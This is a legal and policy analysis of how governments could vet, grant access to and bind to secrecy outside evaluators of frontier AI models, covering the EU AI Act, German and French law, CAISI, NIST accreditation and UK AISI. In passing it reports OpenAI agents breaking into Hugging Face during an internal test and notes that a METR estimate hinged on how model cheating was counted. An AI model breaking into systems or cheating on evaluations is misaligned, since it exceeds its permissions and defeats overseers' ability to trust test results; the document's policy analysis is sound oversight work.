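A government can check people without classifying what they see. Since 2002 anyone in the United States who works with the most dangerous pathogens has needed a security risk assessment from the FBI. The FBI checks each person against a fixed list of disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, and this usually takes weeks. Foreign scientists can pass, although the law excludes most nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Researchers can still publish their results in journals.

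Nuclear power plants are a closer parallel, because the secrets there belong largely to private companies. A plant's security plans are "Safeguards Information", which is unclassified but protected by statute. Someone who wants to see them needs a reason, a criminal record check based on fingerprints, and a finding that she is trustworthy. The regulator can fine anyone who discloses them without permission, and a wilful breach is a crime. So Congress can protect a company's information, and require vetting for the people who see it, without a born-secret rule.

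Two other possible models have important gaps. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) set up a uniform system for sensitive material that is not classified. It mainly covers information that the government holds or that others handle on its behalf, so a company's weights would fall outside it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which Hurel and colleagues describe, vets security researchers before giving them more permissive models. It is quick and does not involve government, but OpenAI writes the criteria, and the programme covers only cybersecurity.

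A tier for AI evaluators could borrow from the pathogen and nuclear rules. A public body would check identity, criminal record, financial interests and links to foreign governments, and decide on published grounds within perhaps 30 days. Rejected applicants would get reasons and a right to appeal. Foreign nationality would prompt closer scrutiny but not automatic refusal. The statute would protect weights, training methods and hazardous details, but allow findings to be published.

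A quick check would miss a patient foreign agent with a clean record, and could miss a trusted insider whose state of mind had changed. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, and he continued working with the bacterium for years afterwards. The lighter tier would therefore suit evaluators who work through an interface and cannot reach the weights. For the few tests that require the weights themselves, a developer could reasonably insist on a fuller investigation, a guarded room and a second person present, without needing the government to classify anything.

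## Independent experts and confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Commission can appoint an independent expert to evaluate a general-purpose AI model on its behalf, order the developer to give that expert access, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the expert but sets no criminal penalty for breaking it, so whether an expert who leaks risks prison depends on national law.

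### From an alert to an evaluation

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules concern "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Before the Office's enforcement powers began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of its staff worked on AI safety. That is a small team for testing every frontier model in depth, and the Act lets the Office use outside experts.

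Article 68 of the amended Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) creates a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk, helps develop tests, and supports national authorities on request. Under Article 90, it can also send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. A majority of the panel must vote for an alert, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. Once the Office has all the information it wants, it has two weeks to act or close the alert.

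Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the records the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The panel can prompt such a request if a third of its members agree and the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) shows that the work is impossible without the information. The AI Office may still refuse. Only the rapporteur and the contributors assigned to the task may read the documents, and only for a limited time.

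Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may use its own staff or appoint experts from the panel or elsewhere. An expert cannot start an evaluation herself, because the right of access belongs to the Commission and she can use it only as the Commission's appointee.

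### How the Commission chooses experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel and caps it at 60 members. The Commission recruited all 60, according to its *AI Scientific Panel*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates their appointment to 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts*.

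Nationality matters, but much less than it does for an American security clearance. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel, if enough qualified people apply. Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the members. A full panel of 60 therefore has up to 12 places for people from elsewhere, such as Americans, Britons and the Swiss.

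During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI models or AI systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Act defines a provider as a company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name, so the rule covers many companies besides the frontier developers. Members sign declarations of interests (including those of close family), of commitment to the public interest, and of confidentiality. The Commission publishes all three with the member's CV. Members must follow the EU's rules on classified information, and the Commission may weigh "security concerns" when it assigns tasks, but the regulation does not require fingerprints or a background investigation.

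A panel member does not automatically become an evaluator under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how the European Commission appoints evaluators. It can hold a public call and keep a standing list of those who pass, appoint panel members directly, or use an ordinary procurement procedure. These rules contain no nationality quota of their own.

When the Commission judges an evaluator's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the evaluator shares with a provider, and any contract between them in at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an evaluator. A strict bar would exclude much of the field, since METR and Apollo Research have both worked inside frontier developers under contract. A lax approach could allow an OpenAI contractor to evaluate OpenAI. The Commission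 could reasonably let evaluators examine any developer except their own recent clients, although a developer would then worry about what its rival's contractor might learn. The developer can submit reasoned objections to an appointment but cannot veto it.

The rules are weakest on what an evaluator does after her appointment ends. She must stay independent during the appointment, but nothing in the regulation delays a later move to a rival developer. The regulation is stricter with outside technical experts whom a company hires to read the Commission's file for its defence. For three years after the investigation, those experts must tell the Commission if they go to work for that company or a competitor. It is odd that an expert who has read a file is checked for longer than an evaluator who may have studied a developer's training methods from the inside.

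### Source code, weights and the fine for refusing

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention model weights. Under the procedural rules of July 2026, access may include the source code, the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The rules permit more access than any evaluator has obtained by contract.

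The rules do not settle whether "access to model weights" could include taking away a copy. Each decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" and must delete it when they no longer need it. This also applies to appointed experts. An evaluator working on the developer's servers can do nearly everything she could with a copy, so the Commission would struggle to show that it strictly needed one.

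A developer might also argue that the Commission has overreached, because an implementing regulation can fill in the details of an Act but cannot add to it. That argument would probably fail, because "further appropriate technical means" is open-ended and the Act gives source code only as an example. The challenge could still delay an evaluation while the EU's courts considered it.

The European Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable because a developer that can watch the tests can learn what the regulator suspects and perhaps adjust the model. But logs are also the best evidence of who copied a file, as the Linwei Ding case showed. If the developer's logs are off, someone else has to record what each expert did. The Commission's rules require experts to maintain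 "appropriate security protocols" but do not specify such a record. The Commission could keep its own logs and have a third party hold them.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For one with a turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is about €1.1 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market where necessary, which may be the greater threat to a company with many European customers.

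The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 92 unchanged but created a parallel route for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. With some exceptions, the AI Office now supervises a system when the same company built both it and the underlying model. A new Article 75a lets the Office demand access and explanations, appoint "independent external experts and auditors", and inspect premises, a power with no equivalent in Article 92.

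The new route also has a better-designed penalty. Article 75c allows periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover for each day it resists an inspection or withholds information that the Office has formally ordered it to provide. For the company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. At that rate, the total would take 219 days to reach the maximum fine under Article 101. But a penalty that grows every day gives the company a continuing reason to comply, which is weaker once it has paid a single fine.

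### Models that have not reached the market

It is uncertain how far these powers apply to unreleased models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, expresses more doubt, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so on this reading the Act's duties might not have applied to the model behind them.

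The definition is an obstacle, but other rules suggest that the Commission can act before release in at least some cases. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In urgent cases, the procedural rules allow it to keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement. That power would be hard to use well if the Commission could never examine a model before its release.

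The answer may therefore depend on the developer's plans. A company about to launch a model in Europe has little to gain from refusing access on a technicality, because the Commission could demand the same access on launch day. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers has a stronger legal argument for refusing and less reason to compromise, but embedded evaluators most want to see these internal models.

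### Enforcement since August 2026

By early December 2026, no evaluation under Article 92 had become public. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said this stage was about requests for information.

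This caution is consistent with the Office's stated approach. The Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough. The Act also allows an evaluation to check compliance only if the documents prove insufficient. Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way in private. Nobody outside the Commission can yet say how much access a developer would grant without resisting, or how an appointed expert would handle what she saw.

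### Who owes secrecy, and to whom

Article 78 of the Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*) requires confidentiality from the Commission, national authorities, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". This plainly includes panel members and the experts whom the Commission appoints. It also seems to include the staff of an organisation that the Commission appoints, whereas a poorly drafted NDA might bind only the organisation. The article protects trade secrets, source code, inspections, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. It does not mention model weights, but those of a closed model would normally count as a trade secret.

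Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main founding treaties, is older and broader. It forbids members of EU institutions, members of committees, and officials and other servants from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about businesses, even after they leave. An outside expert does not clearly belong to any of those groups, so the Commission wrote into both implementing regulations that experts must comply with Article 339.

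Neither article forbids all disclosure by an expert. The EU's General Court held in *Bank Austria* (2006) that professional secrecy covers information if only a few people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret deserves protection. A company's interest in hiding the details of its own unlawful conduct generally does not deserve protection. The duty of secrecy might therefore not cover a finding that a developer broke the Act, even though it covers the training method described in the same report.

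Article 78 also makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. On its face, this is more generous than the American immunity for confidential reports, because "misconduct" is broader than illegality and the disclosure need not go to an official. But the exception applies only to the protection of trade secrets. An expert who published the same material might still compromise an inspection or national security, both of which Article 78 protects separately.

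A further clause preserves the "dissemination of warnings", but it refers to the Commission, the member states, their authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that assess high-risk AI systems), not to individual experts. An evaluator who thinks the AI Office is ignoring a danger can, if she is on the panel, try to persuade 31 members to issue an alert, but the alert goes back to the AI Office. She may also have protection under the EU's whistleblower directive, which the Act extends to reports of infringements. That would help her less if the developer had built something dangerous without breaking any rule.

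The EU's own rules provide very little punishment for experts who breach confidentiality. If an expert appointed under Article 92 fails to protect confidential information, the Commission may end her appointment. For panel members, the regulation allows "all appropriate measures" but names only dismissal. The fines in Article 101 apply only to providers of general-purpose models. Those in Article 99 apply to "operators", such as companies that sell or use AI systems, and to notified bodies.

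A notified body, such as one that assesses the software in medical devices, must have procedures to ensure that its staff meet their duty of confidentiality, and it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover if it does not. It seems strange that an organisation that inspects the weights of a frontier model for the Commission faces no equivalent fine.

The developer can sue the EU, which under Article 340 of the Treaty must compensate for damage that its institutions or servants cause in performing their duties. The most instructive precedent involves Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche who secretly gave the Commission evidence of the company's anticompetitive practices. The Commission handed over documents that allowed Roche to identify him. Swiss police arrested him on New Year's Eve 1974, and a Swiss court later convicted him of economic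 espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality under what is now Article 339 and owed him half of his losses. It held Adams responsible for the other half because he had not been careful enough.

A developer might likewise win damages for leaked weights if it could show a serious breach by the Commission. The EU has far more money than a small nonprofit, so this partly solves the problem of an evaluator who cannot pay. But the developer would have to prove that the Commission was at fault or answerable for the expert, and compensation might come many years after the leak. The Adams case also shows that a person who gives a company's secrets to its regulator in good faith can go to prison under another country's law.

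### A leak under German law

The EU has no general criminal code under which it could charge an expert who leaks confidential information, so national prosecutors would have to bring the case under their own law. Germany, for example, has a procedure for formally binding outsiders to official secrecy. The Verpflichtungsgesetz, a 1974 statute, applies to people who work for a public authority without being civil servants. A representative of the authority explains the person's duties aloud and warns her of the criminal consequences of breaking them. She signs a written record and normally keeps a copy. From then on, the main secrecy offences in the German criminal code apply to her much as they do to an official.

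The procedure resembles the US Census Bureau's sworn status, though the possible prison sentences are mostly shorter. A court can impose a fine instead for any of these offences.

| Offence in the German criminal code | What the prosecutor must show | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing another's secret (section 203) | Deliberate, unauthorised disclosure of a secret learned in the role, including a trade secret | 1 year, or 2 if done for payment, to enrich someone or to cause harm |
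| Exploiting another's secret (section 204) | Unauthorised use of the secret for economic gain | 2 years |
| Breach of official secrecy (section 353b) | Unauthorised disclosure that endangers important public interests | 5 years |

Suppose a researcher in Berlin sits on the scientific panel. A German market surveillance authority (a regulator that checks products on sale) asks the panel for help with an investigation and formally binds her under the 1974 statute. She learns how a developer trains its models and describes the method to a friend at a rival company. The disclosure is an offence under section 203, punishable by up to a year in prison, or two years if the friend paid her. The prosecutor does not need to prove why she did it, a requirement that defeated the espionage charges against Ding. The developer would normally have to file a formal complaint before prosecutors could act.

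If she leaked the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, section 353b would probably apply, with a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecution requires official authorisation, so a government that wanted to avoid an embarrassing trial could prevent it. If she posted an access key online by mistake, she would have committed none of these offences, because they all require a deliberate act. German law therefore has the same gap for carelessness as American trade secret and computer crime laws.

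The case is less clear if the Commission appoints her under Article 92, because the Commission is not a German authority and the 1974 statute does not obviously allow German officials to bind someone on its behalf. But sections 203 and 353b of the German criminal code also apply to "European officials", a category that includes people entrusted with carrying out tasks of the European Union. An expert who evaluates a model for the Commission seems to fit this category. If so, she could face prison even if she never went through the German ceremony. This reading of the code is reasonable but untested for AI evaluators.

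If a court rejected it, prosecutors could fall back on Germany's trade secrets law, which allows up to three years in prison, or five in some serious cases. They would then have to prove a motive, such as self-interest or an intention to harm the developer. A special status in Germany would therefore mainly make a case easier to prove, and the trade secrets law may carry the longest sentence for an ordinary commercial leak.

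Section 203 is a risk for an evaluator who wants to warn the public. It covers any fact that few people know and that the company has a legitimate interest in keeping private, even if the fact has no commercial value. An unpublished test failure might qualify. The evaluator could argue that she acted to avert an immediate danger, which German law accepts as a defence when the danger clearly outweighs the harm of the disclosure. But she would have to make that argument after publishing, and she would risk a criminal record if it failed.

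Her colleagues on the panel could face different rules for the same act. In France, for instance, anyone who reveals a secret entrusted to them through a job or a temporary assignment faces up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, even if they never took part in a ceremony. Laws in other countries may cover fewer people. Even a developer that trusted German law would have to ask where each expert lived and worked, and where a leak was likely to happen.

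The EU could reduce these differences with a directive requiring every member state to criminalise deliberate leaks by appointed evaluators. It did something similar for insider dealing in 2014. Until then, the Commission could ask national authorities to bind its experts formally where national law allows it. Either measure should clearly exempt warnings, because a uniform criminal penalty would also deter experts in every member state from speaking out.

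### Evaluators whom developers engage

Most outside evaluators in Europe will probably never receive a public appointment. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promise to use qualified, independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. A signatory can go without external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call of 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.

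Under the code, evaluation teams should have enough access for the risk and method in question. As appropriate, this can include activations, gradients, the chain of thought, and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code does not guarantee a copy of the weights. The developer initially decides what is "appropriate", though the word is sensible in a code that covers many kinds of test. An evaluator who disagrees can decline the work or complain to the AI Office, but cannot order the developer to provide more access.

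The AI Office is trying to define who counts as qualified and independent. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and in October it published its views in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It intends to score evaluators on knowledge of the relevant risk, skill at testing models, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The scores will not make anyone eligible for the panel or for work under Article 92. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had already excluded the requirements for those roles from the workshop.

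The two kinds of evaluator may have the same skills, and even be the same people at different times, but their legal positions differ.

| | Expert appointed under Article 92 | Evaluator engaged by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses her? | The Commission | The developer |
| Who decides what she sees? | The Commission, subject to review by the courts | The developer, under its contract and the code |
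| What happens if the developer refuses access? | A fine for the developer | No direct remedy, though the developer may fail to comply with the Act |
| Where does her duty of secrecy come from? | Articles 78 and 339 | Mainly her NDA |
| What can she lose by leaking? | Her appointment, plus any penalty in national law | Damages, future work, and any penalty under trade secret law |

Article 78 probably does not bind the developer's evaluators, although one could argue that they too are "involved in the application" of the Act. The rest of the article deals with authorities and the information they collect, whereas a developer's evaluator helps a private company meet its own obligations. If the article did cover these evaluators, every law firm and consultant that advised a developer on the Act would owe the same public duty of secrecy. A cautious developer will therefore keep using NDAs.

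An expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 has a stronger right of access than a developer's evaluator, but may have less freedom to publish. Neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules require the Commission to publish an evaluation, and an expert who released her findings without permission would risk breaching Article 78. A developer's evaluator may see less, but she can negotiate for the right to publish before she starts. The public could therefore learn more from a METR report based on moderate access than from an unpublished Commission evaluation that examined the model's weights.

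The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It has asked experts what embedded evaluators should be able to see, when a developer may redact or delay their reports, and whether a regulator such as the Office could grade the evaluators. Public grades would come close to accreditation, though they would give evaluators no right of access and impose no new duty of secrecy.

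Another of its questions is how to credit work an evaluator did under a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator's best evidence of competence may be a report she cannot show anyone. The AI Office already has a duty of confidentiality under Article 78, so it could read such reports with the developers' consent and publish only the grade. A private accreditor would first have to negotiate an NDA with every developer.

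## US and UK government safety institutes as accrediting bodies

The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests frontier models before release. Unlike the European Commission, neither can order a developer to give it access, and neither accredits outside evaluators. But both employ people who can judge the quality of an evaluation, so they are natural candidates to accredit evaluators. Their staff also face criminal penalties for some leaks, and a government might extend that duty of confidentiality to outside evaluators instead of creating a new one.

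### CAISI's agreements and authority

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

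Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and later renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement does not mention model weights or activations.

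The Next Web describes the agreements as voluntary commitments, not contracts, and says a company can withdraw at any time. No statute requires a developer to submit a model. CAISI cannot demand documents, delay a release or fine anyone, so a company that discovered a dangerous capability could lawfully sell the model without submitting it to CAISI.

CAISI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Next Web puts CAISI's staff at fewer than 200. With 200 staff, the budget would be $50,000 a person with nothing left for computing, so either the real number is much lower or many salaries come from other budgets. CAISI could not vet a large profession without more money.

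### How CAISI fell silent in 2026

In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned a few months later. In November the head of NIST was still acting director.

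The executive order of 2 June set up classified testing for cyber capabilities and gave the National Security Agency the leading role. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes from a draft that the White House had rejected in May. The government would get up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted, which gave CAISI's parent department a say in the process but not control of it.

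Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order (Fortune, 2026), which required little of them. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit for AI models. That clause is about models, so it would not prevent an agency from accrediting the people who test them, but the order does not create a scheme for doing so.

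Officials also had until 1 August to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished on time, but on 4 August Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to release the document. Because the framework remained unpublished, a company that had not been briefed could not easily judge what it would be joining, and an outside evaluator could not compare its methods with the government's.

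CAISI then stopped publishing its assessments, reportedly on White House instructions, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the agency more prominence and money. CAISI might gain influence over policy but lose the credibility it would need as an accreditor.

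### Who owes secrecy when CAISI holds a company's secrets

A developer that shares information with CAISI has some protection under 18 U.S.C. § 1905. Lawyers call it the Trade Secrets Act, although it is separate from the laws on trade secret theft. It applies to four groups:

- officers and employees of the United States or any of its departments and agencies
- people acting on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac
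- agents of the Justice Department under a particular antitrust statute
- employees of private organisations assigned to an agency under chapter 37 of title 5, an exchange programme for technology staff.

Any of these people commits a crime by disclosing, without legal authority, certain business information they learn through their official work. This information includes trade secrets, processes, operations, "style of work" and financial details. An appeals court held in *United States v. Wallington* (1989) that the official must at least know the information is confidential. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the official wanted to make money or hurt the company.

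The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine, normally up to $100,000, and the official must also be removed from the job. A CAISI employee who published a developer's training methods on principle would be easier to convict than an outsider charged with trade secret theft, but would face a maximum of one year in prison instead of ten. Leaking a census form carries up to five years.

The wording may also fail to cover former officials. It covers a person who discloses information while "being" an officer or employee, but covers someone from the exchange programme who "is or was" assigned to an agency. A former CAISI employee could argue that Congress chose to include former exchange participants but not other former officials. A court might reject the argument, but a developer would worry most about what an evaluator does after leaving. A statute for evaluators should use "is or was"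 for everyone it covers.

A developer also cannot sue an official under the Act, as the Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). It can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its secrets, but this only helps if it knows about the release in advance.

Outside evaluators are normally in none of the four groups. A METR researcher who tests a model under a contract with OpenAI does not work for the government. Even a researcher whom CAISI hires as an independent contractor is not ordinarily an "employee", so her duty of secrecy comes from her contract and the general law on trade secrets. Congress named certain outsiders in the Act, which makes it harder to argue that "employee" also covers outsiders it did not name.

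### Turning an outsider into a temporary official

An agency can bring an evaluator under the Trade Secrets Act by giving her a position in the government.

| Route | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary appointment as a "special government employee" | Anyone the agency is able to hire | 130 days in any 365 |
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits | Two years, extendable to four; closed to commercial firms |
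| Technology exchange under chapter 37 | Employees of private companies | The power to start new assignments lapsed in 2007 |
| Appointment to NIST as a critical technical expert | Specialists whom NIST selects | 15 posts |

The first route comes close to sworn status. Federal appointees take an oath of office, and the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) covers special government employees even if they work unpaid. Their 130-day limit would be enough for most evaluations. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI, for example, amounts to fewer than 90 working days. A researcher assigned under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can stay on her own employer's payroll, and that law expressly treats her as a federal employee under the Trade Secrets Act.

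If CAISI appointed a METR researcher for 60 days to test an unreleased model, ethics officials would first check her finances and her ties to developers. Federal employees commit a crime if they work without a waiver on a matter in which they or their outside employer has a financial interest. An Apollo employee might therefore be unable to evaluate OpenAI while Apollo had a contract with the company. Once the METR researcher took the oath, she could go to prison for leaking the developer's training methods.

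The appointment would not give her access to the developer's systems. CAISI's agreement with the developer would still determine what she could see, and the developer could withdraw from it. She might also lose the freedom to publish, because a temporary official needs the government's permission to reveal confidential business information, and CAISI has stopped publishing even its own assessments.

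Federal whistleblower law protects many employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But a public disclosure loses that protection if a statute specifically prohibits it, and the government could argue that section 1905 does so. A confidential report to an agency's inspector general would be safer. Congress would also need to clarify that the protection covers temporary appointees and assigned researchers, some of whom may fall outside the usual definition of a federal employee.

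Congress could avoid these complications by imposing the duty directly on outsiders, as it has done for chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone who gets access to a manufacturer's protected information through the Act and wilfully discloses it can go to prison for a year, whether or not they work for the government. A doctor may still tell a patient what the patient was exposed to if treatment requires it. The Act generally does not protect health and safety studies from disclosure, except for details of the manufacturing process that appear in them.

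This is a good template for AI because a similar statute could protect weights and training methods while leaving evaluators free to publish whether the model was safe. It is less useful for hazardous findings. A study showing that a solvent causes cancer does not help anyone misuse it, but a transcript showing how a model designs a pathogen would have to stay secret even though it is safety information.

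### NIST's programme for testing laboratories

NIST has accredited testing laboratories since the 1970s through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). These laboratories test items such as asbestos samples, body armour, encryption products and voting machines. A laboratory applies, pays fees and names the tests it wants to perform. NVLAP's assessors then judge the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. They inspect its staff, equipment and records, and may give it samples whose correct results they already know.

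Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent to do certain tests, not whether a particular product is safe. An evaluator accredited to test models for cyberattack skills would have no official standing to judge whether those models deceive their users.

NVLAP could add AI evaluation without a new law. Its regulations let a company or government agency request a new field, and the head of the programme can approve it after consulting the public. The greater obstacle is technical, because the standard calls for a laboratory to use validated methods and know how uncertain its results are. Some AI tests might qualify, such as an exercise in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden file. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and an assessor could not have used a reference sample to determine which way of counting was right.

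Accreditation would therefore probably begin with narrow, repeatable tests. Developers could then come to prefer officially recognised tests over more exploratory work, which might find worse problems. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers inspection bodies that rely on professional judgement and might suit embedded evaluators better, although NVLAP was designed for laboratories.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to make legally enforceable commitments, usually through a contract, to keep its clients' information confidential. A laboratory that leaks this information could lose its accreditation and be sued, but accreditation does not make leaking a crime. NVLAP also accredits the organisation rather than each researcher.

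An accredited laboratory also has no right to demand products. Manufacturers submit encryption products for testing because federal agencies must generally buy products that have passed it. The government could likewise buy AI models only from developers that had admitted an accredited evaluator. With large federal contracts at stake, this might be nearly as persuasive as a legal order. But it would work only on developers that want government customers, and it would not easily cover models that a company keeps for its own researchers.

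### What the Senate bill would change

The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, could give CAISI a firmer legal basis. NIST would have to establish CAISI under a new section of NIST's governing statute within 90 days of the bill's passage, so a future administration could not simply abolish it. CAISI's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. It would assess AI systems using only public information or what companies chose to provide, and it would gain no enforcement authority.

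The bill goes further on confidentiality. If a company marks the content it provides as confidential, the public could not obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, and only the company and CAISI could access it. NIST could share aggregated information with the public and other agencies after removing details that identify the source.

This would reassure developers, but each developer alone would decide what counted as confidential. It might mark everything it supplied, including the model, and then argue that transcripts of the model's answers were confidential too. A report on a single named model is neither aggregated nor anonymous. The bill does not expressly forbid CAISI from publishing its own conclusions about a model, but it would give the developer a plausible objection to any detailed report. The Senate could fix this by stating that CAISI's findings are not the developer's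 content.

The bill's limit on access might also require experts from other agencies, who now take part in CAISI's evaluations, to join CAISI first. White House officials would apparently lose any right to read a company's confidential files, which may be the bill's most useful protection against political interference. Outside evaluators would have no access unless CAISI appointed them.

The bill gives evaluators a place in a consortium that NIST would consult at least quarterly, but membership would not bring accreditation or access to secrets. A separate seven-year programme would test models at national laboratories, partly to encourage a "third-party ecosystem", but it would not require anyone to disclose trade secrets. The most practical change for an outsider who wants deeper access may be a clause that raises the number of critical technical experts NIST can appoint from 15 to 30.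 That would let more specialists work under the Trade Secrets Act at any one time. Bills in the House would go further by licensing independent evaluators.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more money than CAISI but no stronger right to access models. Ministers created it in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without an act of Parliament, and developers give it access by agreement. In July 2024 the government promised legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

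UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. It also applies to "government contractors", which include anyone who provides services for a minister's purposes or works for a firm that does. An outside expert hired by UK AISI to attack a model's safeguards would probably count as a contractor, but one hired by the developer would not. "Signing" the Act is only a reminder of duties that people already have.

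The Act therefore covers a wider range of people than the American law, and it still applies after they leave. But it protects only certain kinds of information, mainly about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. It does not protect commercial secrets. The category most relevant to AI is information whose disclosure results in a crime or would be likely to.

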